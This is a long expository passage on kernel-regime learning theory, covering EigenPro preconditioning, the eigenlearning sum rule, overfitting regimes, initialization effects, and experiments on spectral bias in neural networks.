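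The exponential kernel also took longer to train. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, needed 143 passes through the MNIST images to match the exact solution for the exponential kernel and 77 for the Gaussian. The decay laws on an interval would suggest that the Gaussian takes longer.

Those laws do not describe images with hundreds of pixels well. The largest eigenvalue of the Gaussian kernel matrix on MNIST was 69 times the 41st, 135 times the 81st, 280 times the 161st and 567 times the 321st. Over this range the eigenvalues fall roughly like 1/n, far more slowly than on an interval.

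### Preconditioning

Ma and Belkin's remedy is a form of preconditioning, which means transforming each gradient step so that different modes learn at more similar speeds. Their method, EigenPro, computes the k leading eigenvectors and shrinks the step along each of them. The effect is the same as training with the kernel

$$\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_{k+1}\varphi_i(x)\varphi_i(x')+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\varphi_i(x)\varphi_i(x').$$

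The largest eigenvalue is now $\lambda_{k+1}$, so the step size can grow by a factor of $\lambda_1/\lambda_{k+1}$. Every mode after the first k then learns faster by that factor, and the final solution stays the same.

Flattening the first k modes helps more when the eigenvalues decay slowly. If they are proportional to 1/n², training learns about k√s modes in s steps instead of √s. With the Gaussian kernel on an interval, it gains little beyond the k flattened modes. For ℓ = 1, flattening the first four modes allows a step size a million times larger. The fifth mode then takes only a few steps, but the sixth takes about 80 and the seventh about 7,500. Eigenvalues decay more slowly on image data, so flattening can help much more there.

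In Ma and Belkin's experiments, k was 160, and they estimated the eigenvectors from a random sample of 4,800 examples. EigenPro reached the accuracy of the exact solution in 6 to 35 times fewer passes through the data than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and each pass took about 20% longer. With the Gaussian kernel on MNIST, it needed 11 times fewer passes. The eigenvalue ratio of 280 applies to full gradient descent. With small batches, by their analysis, the gain is closer to the square root of that ratio, about 17. On about a million frames of recorded speech from the TIMIT collection, EigenPro reached an error of 31.7% in 3.2 hours on one graphics processor. An earlier kernel method reached 33.5% in 7.5 hours on 1,024 virtual processors.

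*Kernel machines that adapt to GPUs for effective large batch training* (Ma and Belkin, 2018) describes the second version, which chooses k to suit the hardware. Larger batches increase the progress made in each step only up to a critical size, which for a stationary kernel is about $K(0)/\lambda_1$. For the kernels used in practice this is usually below 10, but a graphics processor can handle batches of 1,000 or more. Flattening the top eigenvalues raises the critical size until it matches the processor's capacity. With this method, training on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, took less than an hour on a single processor.

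In both of these versions the fitted function has one coefficient for every training example, so the model grows with the data. The third version, from 2023, avoided this by building the model from a separate set of points, called centres, but it had to project the solution back onto the centres after every batch. The fourth version projects only once every several batches. Abedsoltan, Ma and colleagues introduced it in *Fast training of large kernel models with delayed projections* (2024), and on ImageNet with 512,000 centres it cut training from about 43 days to about 3 hours. They used the exponential kernel in these experiments, citing its simple implementation and strong results, although it had come last in most of the 2017 comparisons.

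Later solvers combine preconditioning with the conjugate gradient method, whose step count grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, not the ratio itself. Memory has limited this approach, because the usual preconditioner needs a table with one row and one column per centre. Vitale, Meanti and colleagues (2026), in *BLOKS*, split the centres into blocks and precondition each block separately, so memory use depends only on the block size. They trained models with up to 3.2 million centres and matched or exceeded the accuracy of existing solvers on standard large data sets.

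## Learning from a limited number of noisy examples

A mode can be easy to learn in the sense that training fits it quickly, which depends on its eigenvalue when data is unlimited. It can also be easy to learn from only N examples, in the sense that the finished fit reproduces it accurately between them, however long training takes. The same kernels can rank in opposite orders by these two measures. On the circle, the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 0.1 needs a training time of about 10³⁵ to learn frequency 20, while the exponential kernel with c = 10 needs about 800. But when training runs to completion on 41 noise-free examples, the theory below predicts that the Gaussian kernel recovers about 98% of that frequency and the exponential kernel about 30%.

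### Recovered shares add up to N

In the kernel regime, a network that starts from zero and trains until it matches every example ends at the kernel regression fit

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i,j}K(x,x_i)\,(M^{-1})_{ij}\,y_j,$$

where M is the kernel matrix and $y_j$ is the training value at $x_j$. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, take a single mode $\varphi_n$ as a noise-free target and measure how much of it the fit contains, $L_n=\int\varphi_n\hat f\,dx$. They call this the mode's learnability. It lies between 0 and 1, and since $\int\varphi_n(x)K(x,x_i)\,dx=\lambda_n\varphi_n(x_i)$, it equals $\lambda_n\sum_{i,j}\varphi_n(x_i)(M^{-1})_{ij}\varphi_n(x_j)$. Now sum over all modes and use Mercer's expansion:

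$$\sum_nL_n=\sum_{i,j}(M^{-1})_{ij}M_{ij}=N .$$

This sum rule holds exactly for any invertible kernel matrix. Many practitioners add a positive number δ, the ridge, to the diagonal of M so that the fit does not follow noise exactly. The shares then add up to less than N.

The individual shares require an approximation. Simon and colleagues treat the values of the eigenfunctions at random inputs as independent Gaussian numbers. The average share is then

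$$L_n=\frac{\lambda_n}{\lambda_n+\kappa},\qquad\text{where κ solves}\qquad\sum_n\frac{\lambda_n}{\lambda_n+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}=N .$$

The fit recovers modes with eigenvalues well above κ and misses those with eigenvalues well below it. Earlier work derived equivalent formulas using statistical physics and random matrix theory, but the sum rule makes the derivation much shorter.

### Twenty examples under 1/n² decay

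Let $\lambda_n=A/n^2$ and δ = 0. The sum has a closed form, and apart from a negligible term the condition on κ becomes

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{\kappa}}-\frac12=N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\kappa=\frac{\pi^2A}{(2N+1)^2},\qquad L_n=\frac{1}{1+\big(\frac{\pi n}{2N+1}\big)^2}.$$

The constant A cancels, so multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change what it recovers. For N = 20 the shares are

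| Mode n | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 0.872 |
| 10 | 0.630 |
| 20 | 0.299 |
| 40 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.017 |

The first 20 modes account for only 12.6 of the 20 units. The other 7.4 are spread over higher modes, each of which the fit recovers poorly. Recovering 90% of mode 20 takes about 94 examples.

Stopping gradient flow at time t has much the same effect as a ridge of N/t, so early in training κ is close to 1/t and additional examples barely help. Later, further training barely helps because κ has settled at its value for zero ridge. For the exponential kernel with c = 1, that value is about 1/(2N²), so with 20 examples κ settles near time 800. Simon and colleagues use this to explain why, as Nakkiran and colleagues observed, networks trained for the same number of steps on small and large sets of images perform alike until further training on the smaller set barely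 helps.

### Recovering one target costs another

No kernel can recover every mode well from N examples, because the modes' shares have a fixed total. Raising one eigenvalue increases that mode's share and can only reduce the others. This trade-off is easy to see on a circle, where all stationary kernels have the same modes. The shares below are for N = 20 and no noise. Each frequency from 1 upwards counts twice, for its sine and its cosine.

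| Frequency | Exponential kernel, c = 10 | Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The Gaussian kernel does better than the exponential kernel on targets with no frequencies above 9, but the exponential kernel recovers at least part of every frequency component.

Fitting a small amount of data can give a larger error than using no data. With one example at $x_1$ and $K(0) = 1$, the fit to $\varphi_n$ is $\varphi_n(x_1)K(x-x_1)$, and on the circle its average squared error is $1-2\lambda_n+\sum_m\lambda_m^2$. For the exponential kernel in the table, the last sum is 0.1. A single example therefore increases the error for every frequency from 3 upwards, by nearly 10% at frequency 10, because the fit is made up mostly of smoother modes.

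The sum rule also gives lower bounds on the number of examples needed to learn a function. The parity function on strings of d bits is 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. When d is odd, for any fully connected network in the kernel regime, at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ modes have shares at least as large as the parity function's, so its share is at most N/2ᵈ⁻¹. With 31 bits and a million examples, its share is at most about 0.1%.

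### How accurate the formula is on an interval

The exponential kernel allows a direct test of the Gaussian approximation. As N grows, its exact fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring data points. The distances from a position x to its nearest data points on either side follow exponential distributions with mean 1/N, and averaging the straight-line fit to a wave over these distances gives

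$$L_n=\frac{\ln(1+w^2)}{w^2},\qquad w=\frac{\pi n}{N}.$$

| n/N | Gaussian approximation | Exact, large N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.022 |

Both columns come from curves that satisfy the sum rule. The approximation overestimates how well the modes below N are learned and slightly underestimates how well those in the far tail are learned, but it is broadly correct.

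The formula can fail more seriously. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) studies a target that jumps from −1 to 1 where the density of the inputs falls to zero. For the exponential kernel, the formula holds when the ridge is well above a threshold that shrinks as a power of N, and fails below it. Without a ridge, it predicts the correct rate of improvement only in the limit of many input coordinates. The formula still matches results on standard image datasets well.

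### Error rates with noise

Suppose each training value contains independent noise of variance τ². Each mode the network learns then also fits some of this noise, which adds about τ²/N to the squared error. Stopping training early therefore reduces the error from noise but leaves more of the signal unlearned.

The rates depend on how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. A target has relative smoothness s if its coefficients make $\sum_nc_n^2/\lambda_n^s$ finite. The case s = 1 is the RKHS, and under 1/n² decay s roughly counts square-integrable derivatives. By time t, training has learned on the order of √t modes, so the noise contributes about √t/N and the unlearned part of the target about $t^{-s}$. The two balance at

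$$t\sim N^{2/(2s+1)},\qquad\text{squared error}\sim N^{-2s/(2s+1)} .$$

Li and colleagues prove this rate for sufficiently wide ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, initialized so that their output starts at zero. On an interval, the proof requires a bounded target with s above ½. The rate is optimal, meaning that no method can achieve a better one for all targets of the same smoothness. Achieving it doesn't require knowing s, because the stopping time can be chosen from a short list of candidates using held-out examples.

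For the exponential kernel on [0,1], the coefficients found earlier give these limiting exponents:

| Target | Largest s | Squared error | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function with a jump | ½ | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N$ |
| f(x) = x | 3/2 | $N^{-3/4}$ | $N^{1/2}$ |
| 1 + cx(1 − x) | 7/2 | $N^{-7/8}$ | $N^{1/4}$ |

The jump is at the boundary of the theorem's condition on s for intervals, although Li and colleagues relax that condition to s > 0 for uniform inputs on a sphere.

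*On the Optimality of Misspecified Kernel Ridge Regression* (2023) cites a proof that ridge regression is optimal when the target function's smoothness s is between 1 and 2. Beyond s = 2, ridge regression's error stops improving as s increases, while the error of early stopping keeps falling.

### Gaussian kernels with fixed and shrinking length scales

A Gaussian kernel can reach the same rates for rough targets. The best number of modes to learn depends on the noise and the target, and is about $N^{1/(2m+1)}$ for a target with m square-integrable derivatives. The training time or ridge that reaches this number depends on the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel with a fixed length scale, the eigenvalue at that mode is so small that the ridge must shrink exponentially in a power of N. *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* (2025) proves that this choice achieves the optimal rate. *Uniform convergence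 for Gaussian kernel ridge regression* (2025) also uses an exponentially shrinking ridge and proves that the fit converges at every point of the unit cube, though its rates may not be sharp.

The alternative is to shrink ℓ as N grows, so that the required modes all have eigenvalues of similar size. *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines* (2020) shows that this gives the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor when ℓ and the ridge both suit N. In practice the target function's smoothness is unknown, but *A Bernstein-type Inequality for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamical Systems* (2015) shows that choosing ℓ and the ridge on held-out data gives a rate whose exponent is arbitrarily close to the optimal one.

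With 1,000 examples and m = 1, the best number of modes is about ten. The time needed to learn the tenth mode on [0,1] is

| Kernel | Time |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ = 0.05 | about 30 |
| Exponential, c = 1 | 400 |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 1 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |

A well-chosen short length scale is thus the fastest of the three, and a long fixed one is hopeless for this target.

The Gaussian kernel with a fixed length scale does better than a rougher kernel when the target is very smooth inside the interval but doesn't satisfy the rougher kernel's end conditions. For f(x) = x with 1,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.1, early stopping with the exponential kernel (c = 1) leaves a squared error of about 0.00012 at best. The Gaussian with ℓ = 1 needs only four modes and reaches about 0.00004, but it has to train for a time of about 100,000 instead of 340. Its advantage grows roughly like $N^{1/4}$,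 where N is the number of examples. On a circle, which has no ends, both kernels learn an analytic target at a rate of 1/N up to logarithms, and the Gaussian's advantage nearly disappears.

Smoothness can also come from the training procedure. Ding, Hu and colleagues add random noise to the inputs during training in *Random Smoothing Regularization in Kernel Gradient Descent Learning* (2023). This averages the kernel over small shifts. If the noise is Gaussian, it multiplies the kernel's spectral density by a Gaussian factor. If the noise level and stopping time are chosen according to N, the error reaches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors, even for targets much smoother than the original kernel. Plain ridge regression achieves the optimal rate only if the kernel has at least half the target's smoothness, a condition that *Convergence of Gaussian process regression* (2021) also derives.

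Smoother activation functions speed up learning, but for a narrower class of targets. *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with activations max(0, x)ᵖ, trained on inputs spread to cover the domain. On a circle, its bound on the largest error at any point falls with the number of examples N like $N^{-1/4}$ for ReLU (p = 1) and $N^{-3/8}$ for squared ReLU (p = 2), up to logarithms. Each bound assumes that the target lies in the RKHS of the corresponding network's tangent kernel, and this space shrinks as p grows.

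### What happens when the fit matches noisy data exactly

Suppose training continues until the fit passes through every noisy value. The theory of Simon and colleagues gives the error on new noisy observations as

$$E=F\Big(\sum_n(1-L_n)^2c_n^2+\tau^2\Big),\qquad F=\frac{N}{\sum_nL_n(1-L_n)} .$$

As N grows, the target's contribution vanishes, leaving an error of Fτ². A perfect prediction would have error τ², so fitting the noise adds (F − 1)τ². F is small when many modes are partly recovered, because the fit then spreads the noise thinly over them. With 1/n² decay, the denominator of F is about N/2, so F is close to 2. The Gaussian kernel on the circle recovers nearly every mode either completely or not at all, so F is much larger. With ℓ = 0.1, F is 35 for 20 examples and about 200 for 100 examples.

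Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use this formula to sort kernels by what happens as N grows:

- Eigenvalues proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with α > 1, give F → α. The cost of the noise stays bounded, which they call tempered overfitting.
- Eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as $n^{-\log n}$, as the Gaussian kernel's do, make F grow without limit. This is catastrophic overfitting.
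- Eigenvalues proportional to $1/(n\log^\alpha n)$, with α > 1, give F → 1, so exact fitting becomes harmless. They know of no standard kernel with such slow decay. A fixed positive ridge also gives F → 1 for any of these kernels, but the fit then no longer matches the data exactly.

*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) reduces this to a single test. Let $r_k$ be the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the (k+1)-th eigenvalue. Exact fitting is harmless if k/$r_k$ tends to zero as k grows, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For a power law the limit is α − 1, which equals the extra error from the noise in the formula above.

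Mallinar and colleagues checked the predictions on spheres, with training values that were pure noise. The error of the exponential kernel levelled off, and that of the Gaussian kernel eventually rose with N. In higher dimensions the rise began at larger N, and on a sphere of dimension about 1,000 it had not begun at a million examples, so a Gaussian kernel can appear to tolerate noise on image data. For the exponential kernel and ReLU networks in d dimensions, α = (d + 1)/d, so the predicted error due to the noise is only τ²/d.

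On an interval, the exact error from noise is easy to calculate for the exponential kernel. A straight line between two noisy points has noise variance τ²((1 − u)² + u²) at a fraction u of the way across, which averages to 2τ²/3. The formula gives τ², so it is correct that the error is bounded but has the wrong constant.

For smoother kernels with power-law decay, the conclusion itself fails when the inputs are random points on an interval. The squared ReLU, for example, has a kernel with α = 4, and its fits are locally smooth curves made of cubic pieces. The closest pair among N random points is typically about 1/N² apart, so fitting the noise at both points gives the curve a slope of order τN² between them. The curve cannot turn abruptly, so it overshoots by about τN before it reaches the next point, about 1/N away. This adds on the order of τ²N to the squared error, which makes the error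 grow with N instead of approaching 4τ². Independent Gaussian features cannot represent such close pairs. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) also reports a qualitative difference in overfitting that theories based on Gaussian features had missed.

Fitting noisy examples exactly does harm even when the kernel's bandwidth is adjusted. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) illustrates this for the exponential kernel in one dimension. The fit is nearly straight lines between the noisy points for a long-range kernel, and zero with a narrow spike at each point for a very short-range one. Intermediate bandwidths do not recover the target either. *Mind the spikes* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of kernels of finite smoothness, the error does not vanish as N grows, even if the bandwidth changes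 with N.

Interpolating noisy data works with a modified kernel, which adds to K(u) a very narrow spike of height δ at u = 0. The fit passes through every noisy value, but away from the data it equals the ridge regression fit with ridge δ. In the spectrum, the spike appears as a long tail of tiny eigenvalues that sum to δ.

### The random function a network starts from

Li and colleagues derive their rates assuming that the network's output starts at zero. An ordinary network starts from a random function $f_0$, so in the kernel regime it effectively has to learn $f^* - f_0$ instead of $f^*$.

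Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization*, determine how rough $f_0$ is for ReLU networks. On an interval, its squared coefficients shrink like $n^{-4}$, so its relative smoothness is any s below 3/2. With d input coordinates the limit is 3/(d + 1). However smooth the true target is, early stopping can then do no better than a squared error of order

$$N^{-3/(d+3)} .$$

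They prove that stopping training at the best time gives an exponent arbitrarily close to this one, and that no stopping time does better when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. On an interval the exponent is 3/4, the same as for f(x) = x with the exponential kernel, so the random start does little harm there. With ten input coordinates the exponent falls to 0.23. With 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, it is 0.004, and halving the error would take about 2²⁶² times as many examples.

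Bowman and Montúfar train the difference of two initially identical copies of the network, which removes $f_0$ and the limit it causes. Chen and colleagues compared the two initializations on artificial data with five and ten input coordinates, using a smooth target and networks whose width was 20 times the number of examples. The error fell faster with N when the two copies cancelled at initialization.

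Chen and colleagues also estimated the relative smoothness of the labels in three image collections as 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.09 for CIFAR-10. All are far above the random function's limit, which is at most 0.004 for images of these sizes. The theory therefore predicts that ordinary initialization severely damages learning on images, but in practice these networks learn them well. They conclude that the kernel regime does not fully explain the performance of real networks. However, the prediction concerns the rate at very large N, and the size of the initial output $f_0$ matters at any practical N. Scaling $f_0$ down by a factor of ten reduces its squared size a hundredfold without changing the exponent.

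## Experiments on the order in which frequencies are learned

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit low frequencies before high ones. A network in the kernel regime learns modes with larger eigenvalues first, so the tangent kernel can explain this bias only if its eigenvalues fall as frequency rises. Most experimenters recorded only the order in which networks learned the frequencies. A few compared the learning speed at each frequency with the predicted eigenvalue, which is a stricter test.

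### Sums of sine waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) named the phenomenon in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 equally spaced points in [0,1]. The target was a sum of ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 periods and random phases. During training they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided its magnitude at each frequency by the target's amplitude there. This ratio approached 1 first for the lowest frequencies and last for the highest.

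In one set of runs, all ten waves had equal amplitudes. In another, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so the highest-frequency wave initially contributed 100 times as much squared error as the lowest. The networks still learned the low frequencies first. This agrees with the kernel law, in which the fraction of a mode that remains at time t, exp(−λt), does not depend on the mode's starting size.

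These runs show the order in which frequencies are learned but do not test the eigenvalues. Rahaman and colleagues also explained the order without a kernel. The Fourier transform of a ReLU network falls as a power of the frequency, and the factor in front of that power can grow only as the weights grow. In their runs, the weight matrices grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. In the kernel regime the weights barely move, so this explanation differs from the one based on eigenvalues, and the experiment can't show which is right.

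"On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks" also tests for a bias toward low frequencies on images of handwritten digits, whose 784 pixels make a Fourier transform impractical. The first experiment added a wave sin(k|x|) to the labels, where |x| is the length of the image vector. Low-frequency noise worsened the best result on held-out images, while high-frequency noise barely affected it because the network fitted the true labels first. The second experiment built the noise from eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, mostly ones with small eigenvalues. The network matched the clean labels at about the 200th iteration and fitted the noise afterwards. The Gaussian kernel is not the network's own tangent kernel, so this experiment also shows only the order in which the network learns the components.

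Xu and colleagues reported the same ordering around the same time and called it the frequency principle. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, they found it across many architectures, activation functions and data sets.

### Training time and the square of the frequency

Basri and colleagues predicted that the time needed to learn a wave of frequency k grows like k², because the eigenvalues of a ReLU network's kernel on a circle fall like 1/k².

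To test this, they trained networks on one frequency at a time and recorded when the error reached 5%. The 1,001 training points lay on a circle, which they placed at a random angle in a 30-dimensional input space. Basri and colleagues then fitted a power of k to the training times:

| Network | Units per layer | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no biases | 4,000 | 2.15 |
| One hidden layer, with biases | 4,000 | 1.94 |
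| Five hidden layers | 256 | 1.94 |
| Ten hidden layers, residual | 256 | 2.11 |

In the residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input. The theory predicts an exponent of 2 in every row. The theoretical curve for each network was multiplied by a constant to match the measurements, since the step size and the number of examples affect the time scale. The experiment therefore tests the ratios between eigenvalues, but not their absolute size.

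In the network without biases, too, training followed the order of the eigenvalues where it differed from the order of frequency. The kernel has eigenvalue zero at frequencies 3, 5, 7 and so on, so the network should learn frequency 4 but not frequency 3. In training, it learned the even frequencies at the predicted rate, but 1,800 iterations on these odd frequencies had no significant effect on the error.

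Another of their runs, often reproduced to illustrate spectral bias, shows only the order in which frequencies are learned. The target was a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14. The network had fitted the frequency-4 wave after 50 epochs (passes through the data) and the whole function after about 22,000. These times differ by a factor of 440 but the two eigenvalues by a factor of only about 15, so the run does not measure the eigenvalues.

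### High frequency first

Fourier features can change the eigenvalues while the target stays the same. Wang and colleagues fitted sin(20πx) + sin(2πx), a wave with ten periods plus a wave with one, at 100 equally spaced points in [0,1]. They used the two networks from their kernel-matrix check, which combine Fourier features of bandwidth σ with four tanh layers. The network with σ = 1 learned the slow wave first, while the network with σ = 10 learned the fast wave first. The paper is inconsistent about which network trained for 1,000 epochs and which for 10,000, but this does not affect the order within each run.

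Wang and colleagues concluded that spectral bias is an "eigenvector bias", a preference for functions that resemble the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Their experiment compares the order of learning with the eigenvectors at initialization, which oscillate faster when σ is larger. It does not compare the decay of each wave with an eigenvalue. That would have been difficult because they trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size separately for each parameter. With Adam, the error no longer follows the law exp(−λt) for the tangent kernel, even if the network is very wide.

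The reversal is also stronger than the theory of infinitely wide networks predicts. The kernel of such a network is a power series, with non-negative coefficients, in the Gaussian kernel of its features. Each power of a Gaussian kernel is a narrower Gaussian kernel whose spectral density falls with frequency, so the density of the whole kernel falls with frequency too. A larger σ flattens the spectrum but never gives a high frequency more weight than a low one.

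If σ is measured in full waves per unit length, as in one of the paper's two formulas for its features, then at σ = 10 the features alone give the slow wave 1.6 times as much weight as the fast one. The layers on top reduce this difference. If σ is measured in radians per unit length, the slow wave's advantage is much larger.

Adam and the random draw of frequencies, both of which the limit leaves out, may explain the reversal. With a hundred frequencies, for example, about eight would fall within half a wave of frequency 1 and about five within half a wave of frequency 10. Chance could easily reverse a difference this small. The experiment shows that low frequencies do not always come first, but it does not confirm the wide-limit eigenvalues.

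A different distribution of frequencies reverses the order even in the limit. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, consider Gaussian frequencies with mean μ instead of zero and standard deviation σ. Averaging cos(bu) over these frequencies gives the kernel

$$K(u)=e^{-\sigma^2u^2/2}\cos(\mu u),$$

and its spectral density is the sum of two bumps,

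$$S(\omega)\;\propto\;e^{-(\omega-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}+e^{-(\omega+\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)} .$$

Combette and colleagues conclude that a network with μ different from zero learns frequencies near μ before low ones, but this holds only if μ is larger than σ. If μ is smaller than σ, the two bumps merge into a single peak at zero and the low frequencies still come first. If μ is well above σ, the reversal is large. On a circle with μ = 10 and σ = 2, both in full waves, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is about 25,000 times the eigenvalue at frequency 1.

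Their main result extends this to deep networks with smooth, bounded activations such as sine and tanh. It assumes that the initial weights have the critical variance, at which the network preserves the similarity between two inputs through arbitrarily many layers. As the width and then the depth go to infinity, the tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to the two inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this stays close to the correlation between the network's input features. The network then learns fastest along the directions in which the features vary most, which are low frequencies only if the features contain mostly low frequencies.

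Combette and colleagues checked the proportionality on sine networks 128 layers deep and 256 units wide, with orthogonal weight matrices. The eigenvalues of the tangent kernel and the correlation matrix agreed almost perfectly across the whole spectrum. This check covers the eigenvalues at initialization, while the reversed order is derived from the kernel.

Wang and colleagues trained a tanh network to solve a differential equation whose solution is sin(2πx) + 0.1 sin(50πx). It failed even after ten million iterations with plain inputs, five layers and 200 units per layer. A smaller network with two sets of Fourier features, σ = 1 and σ = 10, reached a relative error of 0.14% in 40,000 iterations. The features helped, but the final error does not indicate the order in which the network learned the two waves.

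### Between the training points

The leading eigenfunctions also affect what a network does where it has no data. Basri and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 32 points on a circle, with a gap between some of them. The network filled the gap with an approximate low-frequency sine wave, although a more direct curve would also have connected the points.

Wang and colleagues used the features with σ = 10 to fit sin(πx) + sin(2πx), which contains only low frequencies, at 20 points. After 1,000 epochs the network matched every point almost exactly but oscillated rapidly between them, so it did not recover the target.

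The sum rule for kernel regression suggests why. If σ is measured in full waves per unit length, the Gaussian kernel of the features has a length scale of 0.016, while neighbouring points are about 0.05 apart. Its first 23 or so eigenvalues lie within a factor of two of one another, so 20 examples can't recover all of these modes well. By the formula of Simon and colleagues, the fit recovers only about 60% of each mode, even the slowest. The rest of the fitted curve consists of faster waves that agree with the missing part at the training points.

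### Measured decay and predicted eigenvalues

The most direct comparison with the eigenvalues is a master's thesis. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs on a circle. Basri and colleagues had derived their eigenvalues for networks in which the output weights stay fixed. Kalvankar trains all the parameters and derives

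$$\lambda_{(0)}=\frac14+\frac3{\pi^2},\qquad\lambda_{(1)}=\frac14+\frac1{\pi^2},\qquad\lambda_{(k)}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{k^2+3}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}&k\ge2\text{ even}\\[2mm]\dfrac1{\pi^2k^2}&k\ge3\text{ odd.}\end{cases}$$

The eigenvalues decrease as frequency increases, from 0.55 at frequency 0 to 0.079 at frequency 2 and 0.0021 at frequency 7. An experiment with this kernel therefore cannot distinguish learning in order of eigenvalue from learning in order of frequency, but it can test the predicted rates of learning.

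Kalvankar drew 4,096 random points on the circle, computed the kernel matrix in the infinite-width limit, and tracked the error in each Fourier mode under gradient descent. The errors decayed at the predicted rates for the first 200 steps. Over 2,000 steps, the errors in the faster modes deviated slightly from the prediction once they had become small, because the Fourier modes are only approximate eigenvectors at random points. The experiment tests the eigenvalues themselves, but in regression with the limiting kernel rather than in a trained network.

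He also tested whether the eigenvalues cause the differences in speed by preconditioning, multiplying each mode's update by the inverse of its predicted eigenvalue. This reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates among the low frequencies from about 330 to 2.3 with 1,024 points and 1.1 with 32,768. The predicted eigenvalues therefore account for nearly all of the spread in learning speeds.

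The kernel of a finite network differs from the limiting kernel because the network's initial weights are random. Kalvankar measured this difference in the low-frequency part of the kernel for 100 random initializations at each width, and found that it shrank as the width grew. At a given width, the difference matters more for high frequencies, whose eigenvalues are smaller.

Trained networks with 128 to 1,024 hidden units still mostly learned the low frequencies first, although the kernel changed during training. The exact order is less reliable. Kalvankar tested only the order, training networks with one and two hidden layers and an attention block (a component of language models) on a target with frequencies 1 to 4. Frequency 1 vanished from the error first in all three. After that the order varied, and in the attention block frequency 4 eventually overtook the others.

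### Changing the activation function

Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* whether a different activation function could remove the bias. They considered the hat function, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there.

They started from a simplified model on [0,1],

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\sigma\!\Big(x-\frac in\Big),$$

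in which only the output weights $a_i$ change. The speed of learning then depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries $\int_0^1\sigma(x-\frac in)\,\sigma(x-\frac jn)\,dx$. These are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the model's tangent kernel, because the two are products of the same operator and its transpose in opposite orders. For ReLU, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalue grows like n⁴, and the large eigenvalues belong to smooth functions. For hats as narrow as the spacing of the grid, the ratio stays bounded as n grows. Narrow hats give a kernel with a short range, so the effect resembles that of raising σ in Fourier features.

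In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer of 8,000 units were trained with Adam to fit sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x at 201 points on [−π, π]. With tanh and ReLU, the error at frequency 1 disappeared well before the errors at 3 and 5. With the hat function, the errors did not follow this order. A test in two dimensions with much narrower hats gave the same result. Both experiments test the order of learning, while the eigenvalues come from the simplified model.

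The choice of initial weights limits the conclusion that hat networks have no spectral bias. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.8 for the hat network and 0.1 for the others. Larger weights also make tanh units vary over shorter distances, so they may explain part of the difference between the hat and tanh networks. For ReLU, scaling the weights and biases together changes only the height of each unit. Hong and colleagues cite an analysis of the tangent kernel in which sigmoid networks lose their spectral bias with a suitable initialization.

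The slope of the hat function jumps, as ReLU's does, so when the hidden weights also train, the wide-limit kernel has a kink at x = x' and its eigenvalues eventually fall like 1/n². With narrower hats, this decay starts at higher frequencies but still occurs, and three frequencies between 1 and 5 are too few to show it.

*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* gives recent, indirect evidence about networks with smooth activations. It applies small networks, with two or three hidden layers of 64 or 128 units, to functions from conformal field theory, which describes systems that look the same at every scale, such as a magnet at its critical temperature. The networks were trained to satisfy a symmetry linking the function's values at z and 1 − z, and to match its behaviour near z = 0 and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the average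 over 100 runs for each problem was typically within a few percent of the known physical function, which seems to be among the smoothest of the candidates.

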